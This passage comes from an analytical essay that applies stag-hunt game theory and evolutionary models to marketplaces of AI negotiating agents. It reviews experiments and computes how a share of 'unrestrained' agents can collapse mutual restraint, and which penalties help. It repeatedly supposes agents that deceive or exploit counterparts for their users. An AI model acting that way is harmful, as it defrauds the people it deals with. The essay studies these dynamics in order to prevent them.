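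The players in Rankin and colleagues' experiment had similar advantages. As Devetag and Ortmann point out, the players knew they would stay with the same seven people for all 75 rounds, so they would meet each one about ten times. In around half of the rounds, stag was the risk-dominant choice, so a group could get used to cooperating when it was easy. AI agents also make deals whose stakes vary, which may give their users the same kind of practice. But a user in a large marketplace may never meet the same counterpart twice, and usually won't see how often other agents were restrained.

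### How common is failure?

Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, in the laboratory and outside it. They argue that the early experiments removed most of what helps people coordinate in ordinary life. Communication helps, and so does keeping the same partner. In an experiment by Clark and Sefton, 60% of players chose stag in the first round if they would keep the same partner, but only 30% did if partners changed. Weber found that large groups could maintain high effort if they started small and grew slowly, as long as newcomers knew the group's history.

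A temporary change in payoffs can also have lasting effects. Brandts and Cooper made high effort more rewarding for a while and then returned to the original payoffs, and effort did not fall all the way back. In Van Huyck and colleagues' experiment, however, effort collapsed a second time, so a marketplace that subsidized restraint for a few months could not count on restraint continuing after the subsidy ended.

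Without such help, players often fail to coordinate on stag. Silva's collection covers 182 sessions with changing partners and no communication, in games where hare was risk-dominant or tied with stag. The average share choosing stag fell from 61% in the first round to 37% in the last. In that last round, at least half of the players chose hare in 71% of the sessions, while at least four fifths still chose stag in 18%. Deals between strangers' agents probably resemble these sessions more than sessions with lasting partners, unless a marketplace tracks reputations.

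### What p* leaves out

p* does not depend on how much better mutual stag is than mutual hare, but an experiment by Kendall, which Silva describes, shows that this difference affects what people choose. Kendall used two games in which P − S was 13 and R − T was 11, so p* was about 0.54 in both. The optimization premium was also the same. But mutual stag was worth 1 point more than mutual hare in one game and 71 points more in the other.

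| | R − P = 1 | R − P = 71 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose stag in round 1 | 64% | 81% |
| Chose stag in round 75 | 50% | 88% |

The 50% was again an average of very different groups. By round 75, everyone in one session chose stag, almost everyone in another chose hare, and the other two sessions were about evenly split.

Silva proposes a measure that takes the reward for cooperation into account. It uses P and T rescaled so that S is 0 and R is 1:

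a = (P − S)/(R − S) and b = (T − S)/(R − S)

The measure, which Silva calls relative salience, compares the pull of stag's payoff with the pull of hare's safety:

[e / (e + eᵃ)] ÷ [eᵃ / (eᵃ + e¹⁻ᵇ)]

Across the ten experiments, relative salience predicted choices better than the basin of attraction, which added nothing statistically significant once relative salience was in the analysis. On average, stag remained the majority choice only when relative salience was above about 1.15. Example B scores 1.45. Example A scores 1.14, so it is borderline, although its p* of two thirds looks clearly unfavorable. The formula is one of several that Silva tried on the same data, so the exact cutoff should be treated with some caution.

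A larger R − P doesn't change which choice is better against a given share of stag players. It seems to affect choices mainly by making people more confident that others will cooperate. In the experiment reported in *To Catch a Stag* (Jagau, 2024), players chose in many games without learning any results, and also stated what they expected others to do. The experiment varied risk dominance and payoff dominance separately, and each had its own effect on choices. Differences in what players expected could explain their reactions to risk dominance and most of their reactions to payoff dominance.

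So p* can be the correct threshold and still be a poor forecast. It is the share of cooperators a player needs, but whether the player expects that many depends on the reward for cooperating, past experience and how often the same people meet. When p* is clearly below one half, as in Example B, most players expect enough cooperation from the start, and the forecast is usually right. When p* is well above one half, cooperation usually declines among strangers who cannot talk, but some groups keep it up for as long as the experiment lasts. The payoffs alone would not be enough to predict whether users in Example A would keep cooperating. A survey of what they expected from each other's agents might be more informative.

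## How errors and imitation move a population between outcomes

If users always follow their payoffs, two marketplaces with the same payoffs could stay at opposite outcomes forever, only because one started above p* and the other below it. In the early 1990s, economists showed that this dependence on history disappears in the very long run if people occasionally make mistakes.

### Counting the mistakes

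Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993) built the best-known model of this kind in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, use a simple version of it, which is easy to apply to 60 users with the payoffs of Example A. In each period:

1. Every user's agent deals once with each of the other 59 agents.
2. Every user then picks the kind of agent that pays better against the mix in the period just past. Nobody looks further ahead.
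3. Each user has a small chance ε of ending up with the other kind by mistake, whatever happens to anyone else.

Without the third step, a population of 60 restrained agents would stay that way forever, and so would a population with none.

A few errors make no lasting difference. If five of 60 restrained users err, the others still see 54 restrained agents among 59, well above two thirds, and the five return to restraint in the next period. But if 20 err at once, each remaining restrained user sees only 39 restrained agents among 59, or 66.1%, which is just below p*. Those 40 users then give up restraint, and the 20 who erred follow a period later.

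Returning to restraint takes about twice as many errors as leaving it. Starting from no restraint, 41 users have to choose restraint by mistake in the same period. Each of them then sees 40 restrained agents among the other 59, or 67.8%, which is enough for them to stay restrained and for everyone else to join them.

In a population of N users, it takes roughly (1 − p*)N errors to end restraint and p*N to restore it. The exact counts for 60 users are:

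| | p* | Errors that end restraint | Errors that restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 0.67 | 20 | 41 |
| Example B | 0.40 | 37 | 24 |

The chance that 20 particular users all err in the same period is ε²⁰, and for 41 users it is ε⁴¹. Once ε is small, halving it makes the end of restraint in Example A about a million times less likely and its return about two trillion times less likely. As errors become rarer, the share of time that the population spends without restraint therefore approaches 100%.

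An outcome is stochastically stable if the population still spends a share of its time there in this limit. The stable outcome is no restraint in Example A and mutual restraint in Example B. Restraint is easier to end than to restore whenever p* is above one half, which is also when no restraint is risk-dominant. The global game led to the same result, but here users know which choice has the higher payoff and react only to what they saw last.

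### Users who see only a sample of past deals

Few users could observe a whole population, but Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, reached the same result for players who know much less. Each player looks at an incomplete record of what others did, chooses the best reply to it and occasionally makes a mistake.

Suppose each user in Example A checks ten recent deals, and restraint pays if at least seven of the ten counterparts were restrained. In a population that has always been restrained, four errors close enough together to fall into one sample are enough to make a user drop restraint. Other users may draw the same four records and drop restraint too. Their choices then enter the record, so the change can continue without further errors. Starting the opposite change, in a population that has never been restrained, takes seven errors.

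In two-player games with two actions, the stochastically stable outcome is again essentially the risk-dominant one, but in larger games the two can differ. In Young's model, the number of errors needed to move the population to another outcome depends on how many deals people look at rather than on the size of the population, so a large population may not need a huge number of coinciding errors to change.

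### How long the long run is

In the first model, the average wait for a change is one divided by the chance that enough users err in the same period. For k errors among N users, that chance is

Σ C(N, j) × εʲ × (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to N

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j users out of N. Example A gives these waits:

| Users | Error rate | Errors that end restraint | Average wait in periods | Errors that restore it | Average wait in periods |
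|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10% | 4 | 39 | 9 | 6 million |
| 12 | 5% | 4 | 450 | 9 | 2.7 billion |
| 60 | 10% | 20 | 1.3 million | 41 | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 60 | 5% | 20 | 175 billion | 41 | 3 × 10³⁸ |

If users reconsidered once a day and erred 5% of the time, 60 restrained users would stay restrained for about 480 million years on average. Stochastic stability correctly identifies which outcome would eventually win, but that may take too long to matter in any real marketplace. For groups of this size, the starting point would in practice determine the outcome, as it does without errors.

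With 12 users and an error rate of 10%, restraint in Example A lasts 39 periods on average, and once lost, it does not return for about six million periods. In Example B, by contrast, 12 users with an error rate of 5% would regain restraint after about 5,400 periods and lose it again only after about 62 million.

Defenders of the theory can reply that these waits result from the particular model used. In that model, every error disappears after one period unless enough others occur at the same time, so the population cannot move gradually to a new outcome. Change comes much faster when people deal mostly with a few neighbors, which a later section covers, or when they learn imperfectly.

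### When mistakes are rarer in a good outcome

The number of errors needed to leave each outcome predicts which one will prevail only if errors are equally likely in both. Bergin and Lipman doubt that they are. If errors represent experiments, people who already earn the highest possible payoff have little reason to make them, while people stuck in a poor outcome may experiment in the hope of reaching a better one.

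Their example is a stag hunt with R = 8, T = 4, P = 6 and S = 0, so p* is 0.6 and the poorer, safe outcome is risk-dominant. They set the error rate to ε when most people play the safe action and ε^a when most cooperate. In a large population, the good outcome becomes stochastically stable if a is above 3/2, the ratio of the safe outcome's basin to the good one's (0.6/0.4).

For 60 users in Example A, a would have to be above 41/20, or 2.05. If users err 5% of the time when there is no restraint, the population spends more time with restraint than without it only if restrained users err less than about 0.2% of the time, which is less than about 1/25 as often.

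Bergin and Lipman also prove, much more generally, that any outcome that can last in a model without errors can be the long-run prediction with errors, given suitable error rates. Adding errors therefore narrows down the outcomes only if there is some reason to think error rates are similar across situations.

The result relies on one error rate shrinking faster than the other. As Bergin and Lipman note, if the rate under restraint is always one twenty-fifth of the other, the original prediction returns as both go to zero. But actual users' error rates are not zero, and in Example A a fixed ratio of 25 is enough to make the two outcomes about equally common when the rates are 0.2% under restraint and 5% without it. If both rates fell to a tenth of those levels, no restraint would be about 10²¹ times as common as restraint.

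### Users who muddle through

In the first model, users choose poorly only through rare errors. Binmore and Samuelson (1994), in *Muddling Through*, instead assume that ordinary learning is unreliable. Players occasionally compare their recent earnings, which include some luck, with a fixed aspiration level. A player who falls short drops the current action and copies that of someone picked at random, with a small chance of copying it wrongly.

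If everyone is restrained, users can only copy restraint, so the population can't change until at least one user makes an error. After that, unrestrained behavior can spread by chance. A restrained user who has a bad period may happen to copy the one unrestrained agent, and another may then do the same. Most such episodes die out because restrained users are still better off on average, but occasionally one carries the population past p*.

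This makes change much faster. Binmore and Samuelson consider a population of 100 with an error rate of 0.1%, in which the risk-dominant action is the better choice once a third of a player's opponents play it. The expected wait for change is about 1.7 × 10⁷² periods in the model of Mailath and colleagues and about 300,000 in Binmore and Samuelson's.

Imperfect learning can also change which outcome wins. In the first model, a population leaves an outcome by jumping out of its basin in one go, so only the size of the basin matters. In Binmore and Samuelson's, it has to make its way out step by step against the pull of the payoffs, and the strength of that pull matters as well. Let gR(p) be the chance that a reconsidering user gives up a restrained agent when a share p of agents are restrained, and gU(p) the chance of giving up an unrestrained one. In a large population, restraint wins if

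average of ln gU(p) > average of ln gR(p)

with both averages taken over all shares p from 0 to 1. Because of the logarithm, very small chances of giving up count heavily. An outcome in which almost nobody is ever dissatisfied is hard to leave even if its basin is fairly small.

In one of their examples, cooperators never give up when they meet only other cooperators, and give up 75% of the time when they meet only defectors. Defectors give up 25% of the time among cooperators and 50% of the time among other defectors. Neither outcome is risk-dominant, but the one with the higher payoff wins, and it would still win if a slight change in these numbers made the other one risk-dominant. In their model, an outcome that both has the higher payoff and is risk-dominant always wins.

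Example A is almost evenly balanced under this rule. Suppose that a user who reconsiders has a 0.5% chance of giving up when earning 10, 20.5% when earning 8, 50.5% when earning 5 and 90.5% when earning 1, with the chance changing linearly in between. The formula then selects mutual restraint. If each chance is one percentage point higher, it selects no restraint. Nobody could estimate users' dissatisfaction that precisely, so the model gives no usable forecast of which outcome will win in games like Example A. It does show that a few users who give up for reasons unrelated to their payoffs can undo the advantage of the better outcome.

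### Copying whoever did well

*Efficient equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching* (Robson and Vega-Redondo, 1996) describes a case in which the better outcome prevails even when it is not risk-dominant. Players meet at random, and the population moves toward whichever action earned more on average in the deals that actually took place, so a lucky pairing can have a large effect.

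Suppose that 60 users in Example A are all unrestrained, and that each makes one deal per period and then copies the kind of agent with the higher average earnings. Two users choose restraint by mistake. They have a one in 59 chance of meeting each other, and if they do, each earns 10 while everyone else earns 5. All the others then adopt restraint because it earned twice as much. Two errors can move a population of any size to restraint in this way, as long as the two users meet.

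Ending restraint is much harder. An unrestrained agent earns 8 if it meets a restrained one, while most restrained agents still earn 10. With e such agents, each paired with a different restrained agent, the average restrained user earns

(600 − 19e)/(60 − e)

This drops below 8 only when e reaches 11. So it takes 11 errors to end restraint and two to restore it, the reverse of the earlier ranking. Restraint would also emerge quickly. With an error rate of 1%, a population without it would adopt it after about 340 periods on average. Robson and Vega-Redondo likewise find relatively fast convergence to the long-run pattern.

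This is the most hopeful result for restraint in this literature, but it needs rather special conditions. Users have to know how well each kind of agent did, and a single deal has to count for a lot. But an AI agent may close hundreds of deals before its user thinks about replacing it. If two restrained agents each dealt with all 59 others in Example A, they would earn an average of about 1.15 while the unrestrained agents would earn about 5.1, so nobody would copy the restrained ones. With that many deals, the lucky pairing no longer matters, and the count goes back to 20 errors against 41. A later section covers simulations in which users of AI agents copy each other.

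### The errors people make

All these predictions depend on what errors are like, which economists have begun to measure. *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games* (Mäs and Nax, 2016) analyzed a laboratory experiment in which people tried to coordinate with others in a network. In 96% of decisions, participants chose what would have paid best if others had repeated their last choices, as users do in the first model. The remaining 4% were not purely random, since people deviated less often when it cost them more, and their deviations followed patterns in their earnings that suggested trial and error. Some people deviated more than others, but there was little sign that deviations clustered in time or among neighbors.

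If people make errors less often when they would lose more, this favors the risk-dominant outcome. In Example A, the first user to leave mutual restraint loses R − T = 2, while the first to leave mutual non-restraint loses P − S = 4, so people should slip out of restraint more often than into it. In Example B the losses are 3 and 2, so the effect protects restraint. Ille extended Young's model to error rates that depend on the size of the loss and found that Young's predictions hold if the payoffs have a form of symmetry, but may fail otherwise.

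Trial and error could work in the other direction, as Bergin and Lipman suggested, because disappointed people have more reason to try something new. In Example A the two effects oppose each other, and it is unclear which would be larger among users of AI agents.

Rare deviations from a behavioral rule can change what a whole group does. In *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions*, Mäs and Helbing (2020) put 20 people on a circle, each linked to the two nearest people on either side. Everyone chose red or blue and earned a point for each neighbor with the same color, plus a bonus for choosing their own favorite. If nobody ever deviated, all players would keep their favorite color. But when the bonus is small, two deviations in the right places can set off a chain that turns the whole circle one color. The rule without errors matched 96% of individual decisions but failed to predict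 what the groups did. With random errors added, the rule predicted group behavior much better, and it also correctly predicted the conditions in which errors would not matter.

In *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, Lim and Neary (2016) found errors that look even less like accidents. They had 12 groups of 20 people play 200 rounds of a game in which two subgroups preferred different outcomes. More than 92% of choices were best replies to the previous round. But most deviations went toward the outcome the person's own subgroup preferred, and some participants said afterwards that they had deviated to show others they were unhappy. Someone who had just deviated did so again about half the time, compared with 3% to 4% for someone who had not.

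Groups in this experiment moved from one outcome's basin to another's between 5 and 27 times in 200 rounds, so leaving an equilibrium does not have to take millions of periods. But the game made these moves fairly easy, because it had a third equilibrium in which each subgroup chose its own favorite, and in one version about three deviations were enough to leave that equilibrium.

Lim and Neary disagree with Mäs and Nax about how people respond to the payoff they lose by deviating. In Lim and Neary's data, the chance of a deviation depended on what the best reply would have earned but not on what the deviation itself would earn. They point out that half of the treatments in Mäs and Nax's experiment had only six possible payoffs, compared with 80 in their own, which makes such a response harder to detect. They also found that deviations became rarer in later rounds. If users of AI agents likewise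 stop experimenting once they are used to a marketplace, the outcome they reach first could last much longer than a constant error rate would imply.

### What a change of agent resembles

Users usually switch agents on purpose, perhaps after a run of bad deals or to see whether a new agent does better. A switch therefore looks more like the trial and error that Mäs and Nax observed than like an accident. Many of Lim and Neary's participants repeated their deviations, and a user may likewise keep the new agent for a while.

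This persistence matters more than the error rate alone. Suppose that 5% of restrained users switch to an unrestrained agent in each period and keep it for ten periods on average. Each user then spends about 20 periods restrained for every ten unrestrained, so a third of the population is unrestrained at any time. In Example A, restraint stops being the better choice at that share, and it would probably collapse within a few dozen periods instead of 175 billion. If users kept the new agent for only one period, fewer than 5% would be unrestrained at any time.

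Experiments with restraint would not restore it in the same way in Example A. If users without restraint tried it equally often and for equally long, only a third of agents would be restrained at any time, and two thirds are needed. In Example B, the same experiments would produce about 20 restrained agents out of 60 on average. Only 24 are needed there, so ordinary fluctuations would soon restore restraint.

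Developers can also change how agents behave. If an update makes an AI model less restrained, every agent that runs on it changes at the same time. The long waits in the first model depend on the assumption that users err independently. If a third of the 60 users in Example A relied on the same AI model, a single update could end mutual restraint overnight. To restore it, an update in the other direction would have to reach more than two thirds of them.

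## How large an unrestrained share ends mutual restraint

The errors in the previous section are temporary, but some agents may stay unrestrained whatever others do, because their users would exploit anyone or never think about replacing the agents. Let u be the share of such agents. The remaining users are adaptive, meaning they adopt or drop restraint according to what they expect or see others do. The largest u at which adaptive users stay restrained depends on the payoffs, how much users differ and how long one waits. The limits below are calculated from the model, so they are only as reliable as its assumptions.

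### The limit when all users have the same payoffs

Suppose the population is large and, as before, users meet unknown counterparts at random. If all adaptive users are restrained, the share of restrained counterparts is 1 − u. Restraint pays as long as this share is at least p*, so it can last only while

u ≤ 1 − p* = (R − T) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

The limit is one third in Example A and 60% in Example B, the same as the size of restraint's basin of attraction.

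In Example A, where u is the unrestrained share, a restrained agent earns its user 10 − 9u on average and an unrestrained one earns 8 − 3u. Both earn 7 when u is one third. If u rises above that, the adaptive users switch to unrestrained agents and everyone ends up with 5, including the people whose agents caused the collapse. Even someone who always exploits others is therefore better off when few people do the same.

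Restraint depends on how often users meet unrestrained agents, so agents that make more deals have more effect. If 10% of agents are unrestrained and each makes five times as many deals as a restrained one, they make up 36% of the counterparts a user meets, which is above the limit in Example A. Users who think that 40% of agents are unrestrained will also drop restraint in Example A, even if the true figure is 10%, and what they see afterwards will seem to confirm their belief.

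The formula also assumes that adaptive users compare payoffs accurately. If they copy one another instead, a much smaller unrestrained share can be enough to end mutual restraint. *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots* (Cardillo and Masuda, 2019) studies the reverse case, in which some players always cooperate and the rest start as defectors. An ordinary player compares payoffs with a randomly chosen player and is more likely to copy that player the larger that player's payoff advantage is.

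In a stag hunt with p* = 0.5, the limit would be 50% if players compared payoffs accurately. When players responded moderately to payoffs, cooperation took over with about 0.4 committed cooperators per ordinary player, or 29% of the population. When they responded only weakly, 0.08 per ordinary player was enough, or 7%. The two actions are interchangeable at p* = 0.5, so the same shares of unrestrained agents would end restraint. The limit falls below 50% because ordinary players sometimes copy a committed player who is doing badly, while committed players never copy anyone.

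### The lower limit in the long run

If adaptive users also make errors, restraint can collapse before u reaches 1 − p*. With N users, a share 1 − u is restrained at best, and errors have to bring it down to p*. That takes about (1 − u − p*)N errors in the same period. Restoring restraint after a collapse still takes about p*N errors. Restraint is stochastically stable only if it is harder to end than to restore:

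1 − u − p* > p*, or u < 1 − 2p*

This limit is 20% in Example B. In Example A, 1 − 2p* is negative, so restraint fails the test even at u = 0.

Each agent that is always unrestrained does the work of one error, and does it in every period. For the 60 users of the previous section, the exact counts are:

| Always unrestrained | Example A: errors that end restraint | Example A: errors that restore it | Example B: errors that end restraint | Example B: errors that restore it |
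|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 41 | 37 | 24 |
| 6 | 14 | 41 | 31 | 24 |
| 12 | 8 | 41 | 25 | 25 |
| 18 | 2 | 41 | 18 | 25 |

In Example B, the counts are equal at 12 unrestrained agents, which is exactly 20% of the population. In Example A, restraint collapses much sooner as the number of permanently unrestrained agents rises. If adaptive users err 5% of the time, the average wait for a collapse is 175 billion periods with none of these agents, 3.4 million with six, about 410 with 12 and fewer than two with 18. The unrestrained share is below the limit of one third in all four cases.

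The long-run limit can also be far too pessimistic. With 18 permanently unrestrained agents, restraint in Example B fails the test, since 18 errors end it and 25 restore it. But at an error rate of 5%, it would last about 2.4 trillion periods on average. It is often more useful to ask how long restraint would last than whether it would last forever. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) takes a similar view. Its simulated agents followed the majority around them, while a committed minority moved about. In many set-ups the minority eventually converted everyone, so the paper measures how long this took.

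Errors that last are more dangerous. If a share e of adaptive users is trying out an unrestrained agent at any given time, the share of restrained agents is (1 − u)(1 − e), and restraint pays only while

u ≤ 1 − p*/(1 − e)

If e is 10%, the limit falls from 33% to 26% in Example A and from 60% to 56% in Example B. In the previous section's case, where a third of users were experimenting at any time, that alone would lower the limit to zero in Example A and 40% in Example B. This adjusted limit is probably more useful than 1 − 2p* for a real marketplace, because it doesn't depend on rare coincidences.

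If a share v of agents never drops restraint, just as a share u never adopts it, restoring restraint takes only about (p* − v)N errors, and restraint prevails in the long run if u − v < 1 − 2p*. In Example A, this requires firmly restrained agents to outnumber firmly unrestrained ones by more than a third of the population.

A few committed agents on each side, meaning people who never change their choice, make little difference in a large population. *Stochastic Imitative Game Dynamics with Committed Agents* (Sandholm, 2012) adds a fixed number of them to a model in which everyone else imitates. Sandholm's reason for including them is that busy people may never reconsider a minor choice. As the population grows, the long-run outcome is the same as in a large population without them.

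How users learn can change the long-run limit. In Robson and Vega-Redondo's model, the 60 users in Example A needed 11 errors to end restraint and only two to restore it. Restraint passes the test in that model with up to eight permanently unrestrained agents, or 13%. But *Equilibrium transitions in finite populations of players* reports a proof that at any fixed error rate, no matter how low, only a small fraction of players choose the action with the higher payoff in the long run if there are enough players.

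### When users have different thresholds

So far, every adaptive user has had the same p*. In practice, users will differ in how much they mind deceiving people, how well they can absorb a loss and how much they have at stake. Building on Schelling's models of residential segregation, *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) showed how much such differences can matter. In that paper's model, a person's threshold is the share of others who must do something before that person will do it too.

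Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. One will riot even if nobody else does, one needs to see a single rioter, one needs to see two, and so on up to 99. The first breaks a window, the second joins in, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the person who needs to see one rioter needed to see two instead, the riot would stop at a single rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would probably describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

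For restraint, a user's threshold is that user's own p*. Let F(r) be the share of adaptive users whose threshold is at most r. If a share r of all agents was restrained in the last round, the share in the next round is (1 − u)F(r), so restraint settles where

r = (1 − u)F(r)

Rearranging gives 1 − u = r/F(r). The limit on u is therefore one minus the lowest value that r/F(r) takes at shares above the average threshold. With normally distributed thresholds, the limits are:

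| Standard deviation of thresholds | Mean 0.4 (as in Example B) | Mean 0.5 | Mean 2/3 (as in Example A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 50% | 33% |
| 0.05 | 49% | 39% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 41% | 30% | 13% |
| 0.2 | 29% | 17% | none |

Differences in users' thresholds lower the limit even when the average threshold stays the same. The most cautious users abandon restraint first, and each one who does adds an unrestrained agent for everyone else to meet. The most tolerant users can't make up for this, because they were already restrained. With the mean threshold from Example A, restraint unravels even without any permanently unrestrained agents once the standard deviation of thresholds exceeds about 0.18.

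Granovetter found the same kind of sudden change in a model of riots, where each person joins once enough others have. In a crowd of 100 with an average threshold of 25, the number of rioters rises gradually to about six as the standard deviation of the thresholds grows, then jumps to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passes 12.2.

### A collapse, round by round

The next table follows two populations whose thresholds have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, for which the limit is just over 30%. Both start with all adaptive users restrained. Permanently unrestrained agents make up 30% of one population and 32% of the other.

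| Round | Restrained share if u = 30% | Restrained share if u = 32% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 68% |
| 1 | 68% | 66% |
| 2 | 68% | 64% |
| 3 | 67% | 62% |
| 4 | 67% | 61% |
| 5 | 67% | 58% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |
| 7 | 67% | 45% |
| 8 | 67% | 22% |
| 9 | 67% | less than 1% |

At u = 32%, 68% of agents start out restrained, so the 4% of adaptive users whose thresholds are above 0.68 drop restraint. This lowers the restrained share to 66%, and about another 2% of adaptive users follow. The share falls by only one to three percentage points a round for several rounds. As it approaches 50%, where thresholds are most common, most of the remaining users drop restraint within three rounds. At u = 30%, the same process begins but stops when no remaining users are close to dropping restraint, and 95% of adaptive users stay restrained.

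Someone watching the second marketplace would see little sign of collapse until about round six. The two populations also look almost the same at first, so knowing u to within a few percentage points would not be enough to tell which one was about to collapse.

In a small marketplace, a collapse may stop early because no user happens to have the next threshold. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, state the general condition. A cascade reaches everyone only if, at every level L, more than L people have a threshold of L or less. Whether a small group meets this condition depends heavily on chance. Granovetter considered crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city in which each threshold from 0% to 99% is equally common. Just over half of these crowds produce one rioter or none, although in a crowd with exactly the city's mix, everyone would riot. Similarly,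 one small marketplace might keep its restraint while another with similar users loses it.

Gaps of this kind may offer less protection than they seem to. Macy and Evtushenko let simulated people occasionally act against their thresholds, about 3% of the time on average at one of the noise levels they used. Small gaps then no longer reliably stopped a cascade, because someone eventually acted before their threshold was reached. This made outcomes more predictable, even though each individual had become less predictable. Noise could also start a cascade in a group where nobody was willing to go first, and its effects were stronger in larger groups.

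Thresholds can also cluster, and restraint may then survive in part of the population. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang, 2026) studies two groups with the same payoffs but different attitudes to risk. In its example, R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, so p* is two thirds for a risk-neutral player, as in Example A. Risk-seeking players make up 30% of the population and cooperate if just over 2% of others do. The other 70% are risk-averse and cooperate only if almost 88% of others do.

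If only the risk-seeking players cooperate, nobody wants to switch. The average payoff is then 1.97, compared with 4 if everybody cooperates and 2 if nobody does. Partial restraint can therefore be slightly worse for users as a whole than none, because so many deals pair a restrained agent with an unrestrained one. In the example, counting errors as before shows that this split is also the long-run outcome. Full cooperation there could survive a permanently unrestrained share of only about 12%, because the cautious majority would stop cooperating above that share.

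### Why removing the cause may not restore restraint

Suppose u passes its limit, restraint collapses, and the marketplace then expels every permanently unrestrained agent. That brings u back to zero, but the adaptive users have dropped restraint too, so they still meet only unrestrained counterparts. Anyone who returned to restraint alone would earn S instead of P. In the population that collapsed at u = 32%, fewer than one user in a million has a threshold low enough to return to restraint first.

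For any u from zero to about 30%, that population can therefore stay at either outcome, depending on its history. By symmetry, the share of always-restrained agents needed to start a recovery when no other agents are restrained is also about 30%. In this model, removing always-unrestrained agents after a collapse does not start a recovery unless always-restrained agents are also added.

Penalties have the same asymmetry, since restoring restraint takes a larger penalty than maintaining it. In the earlier variant of Example A that penalizes deception, a penalty of 2 is just enough to sustain universal restraint if no agents are permanently unrestrained. A penalty of 4 sustains restraint even if up to a third of agents are permanently unrestrained. But after a collapse, users return to restraint on their own only if it is the better choice for them when nobody else is restrained, which requires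 a penalty above 8. A marketplace could raise the penalty above 8 until restraint recovered, then lower it back to 4.

Users could also agree to switch together. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, describes people trapped in an inferior equilibrium, each waiting for the others to switch. When both outcomes can sustain themselves, he notes, people only need to expect one another to switch, and nobody needs to enforce the better outcome after enough of them have.

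In Example A, "enough" means two thirds of all agents. If 20% of agents are permanently unrestrained, 83% of the adaptive users have to take part, compared with 50% in Example B. A smaller group can still benefit from switching, as Schelling points out, if it can hold its members to the agreement. Restrained users earn more than they did without any restraint once their share exceeds

(P − S) / (R − S)

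This is 44% in Example A and 29% in Example B. Below p*, though, each member would gain by leaving the group, so the agreement needs a way to bind them.

If the share u of permanently unrestrained agents is too large, no agreement helps. Schelling's example is whalers, for whom limiting the catch is pointless when enough others hunt without limit. In Example A, once u exceeds five ninths (56%), adaptive users earn less when all of them are restrained than the 5 they would get without restraint. When u is between 33% and 56%, they would gain from a binding agreement but cannot rely on restraint to sustain itself. In Example B, this range is 60% to 71%.

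The cost of changing agents makes both outcomes more persistent. In Example B, a restrained agent's average advantage over an unrestrained one is 5 × (p − p*), where p is the share of restrained counterparts. If switching costs the equivalent of 0.5 per deal, users switch only when p is more than 0.1 from p*. Restrained users therefore stay restrained until fewer than 30% of their counterparts are, which raises the limit on u from 60% to 70%. But unrestrained users return to restraint only when more than 50% of their counterparts are restrained.

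*The Evolution of Coordination under Inertia* (Norman, 2003) added switching costs to Mailath and colleagues' model. Mixed populations near p* could then persist in the short to medium run, but they still settled on the risk-dominant outcome in the long run.

### Which payoff changes raise the limit most

The limit 1 − p* depends only on the ratio of P − S to R − T, so doubling R − T has the same effect as halving P − S. In Example A, either change raises the limit from one third to one half. A change of a fixed size helps most when it applies to the smaller of the two differences. That is R − T in Example A and P − S in Example B. Changing payoffs by one unit has these effects:

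| Change | 1 − p* in Example A | 1 − p* in Example B | 1 − 2p* in Example A | 1 − 2p* in Example B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 60% | below 0 | 20% |
| R up by 1, or T down by 1 | 43% | 67% | below 0 | 33% |
| S up by 1, or P down by 1 | 40% | 75% | below 0 | 50% |
| T and P both down by 1 | 50% | 80% | 0 | 60% |
| T down by 1 and S up by 1 | 50% | 80% | 0 | 60% |

A penalty on every unrestrained agent, whichever kind of counterpart it meets, lowers both T and P. A refund from a deceiver to a restrained victim lowers T and raises S. These measures do more than the others because each makes exploitation less rewarding and restraint less risky. A refund also gives the victim a reason to report the deception.

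These amounts are averages per deal, so they depend on how often the marketplace detects deception. If it catches one deception in five, an average penalty of 1 requires a fine of 5. Mistaken fines undo part of the benefit. If the marketplace also wrongly fines restrained agents in 5% of their deals, the fine costs an unrestrained agent an average of 1 per deal and a restrained one 0.25. The effective penalty is then 0.75, and the limit in Example A rises to 46% instead of 50%. Even a large fine would do little about lies that nobody can check.

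Penalties can have a larger effect when users differ. With a standard deviation of 0.1, lowering the average threshold from two thirds to one half raises the limit from 13% to 30%. Making users more alike also raises the limit. If the average threshold is one half, reducing the standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.1 raises it from 17% to 30%. A marketplace that insured users against being deceived might both lower the average threshold and make users more alike, since the most cautious users would gain the most from the insurance.

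Mohammadi and colleagues examined a related remedy, in which a planner makes some players more willing to take risks. They had in mind autonomous agents whose designers can retrain them. Full cooperation becomes the long-run outcome if the planner changes enough players by a large enough amount. Making a few players extremely bold isn't enough, and neither is making nearly everyone slightly bolder. However bold a player becomes, it adds at most one cooperator for the others to meet, so the cautious players give up their caution only when there are many such cooperators.

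## How group size, networks and choice of partner move the limit

The limit 1 − p* applies when agents deal in pairs and any two are equally likely to meet. It can fall sharply if a task needs many restrained agents at once. It can move either way if users deal mainly with a few neighbors, and it rises if restrained users can find each other.

### Tasks that need every agent

Suppose several users' agents share confidential data for a joint task. The task fails if any agent exploits the data for its own user. If all the agents are restrained, each user earns 20. If the task fails, users with restrained agents earn 0. An unrestrained agent earns its user 12 whatever the others do.

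With two agents, restraint pays if 20p is at least 12, so p* is 0.6 and the limit on u is 40%. With n agents, all n − 1 others have to be restrained. If they come together at random, the chance of that is pⁿ⁻¹, and the limit becomes

u ≤ 1 − 0.6^(1/(n − 1))

| Agents in the task | Limit on u |
|---|---|
| 2 | 40% |
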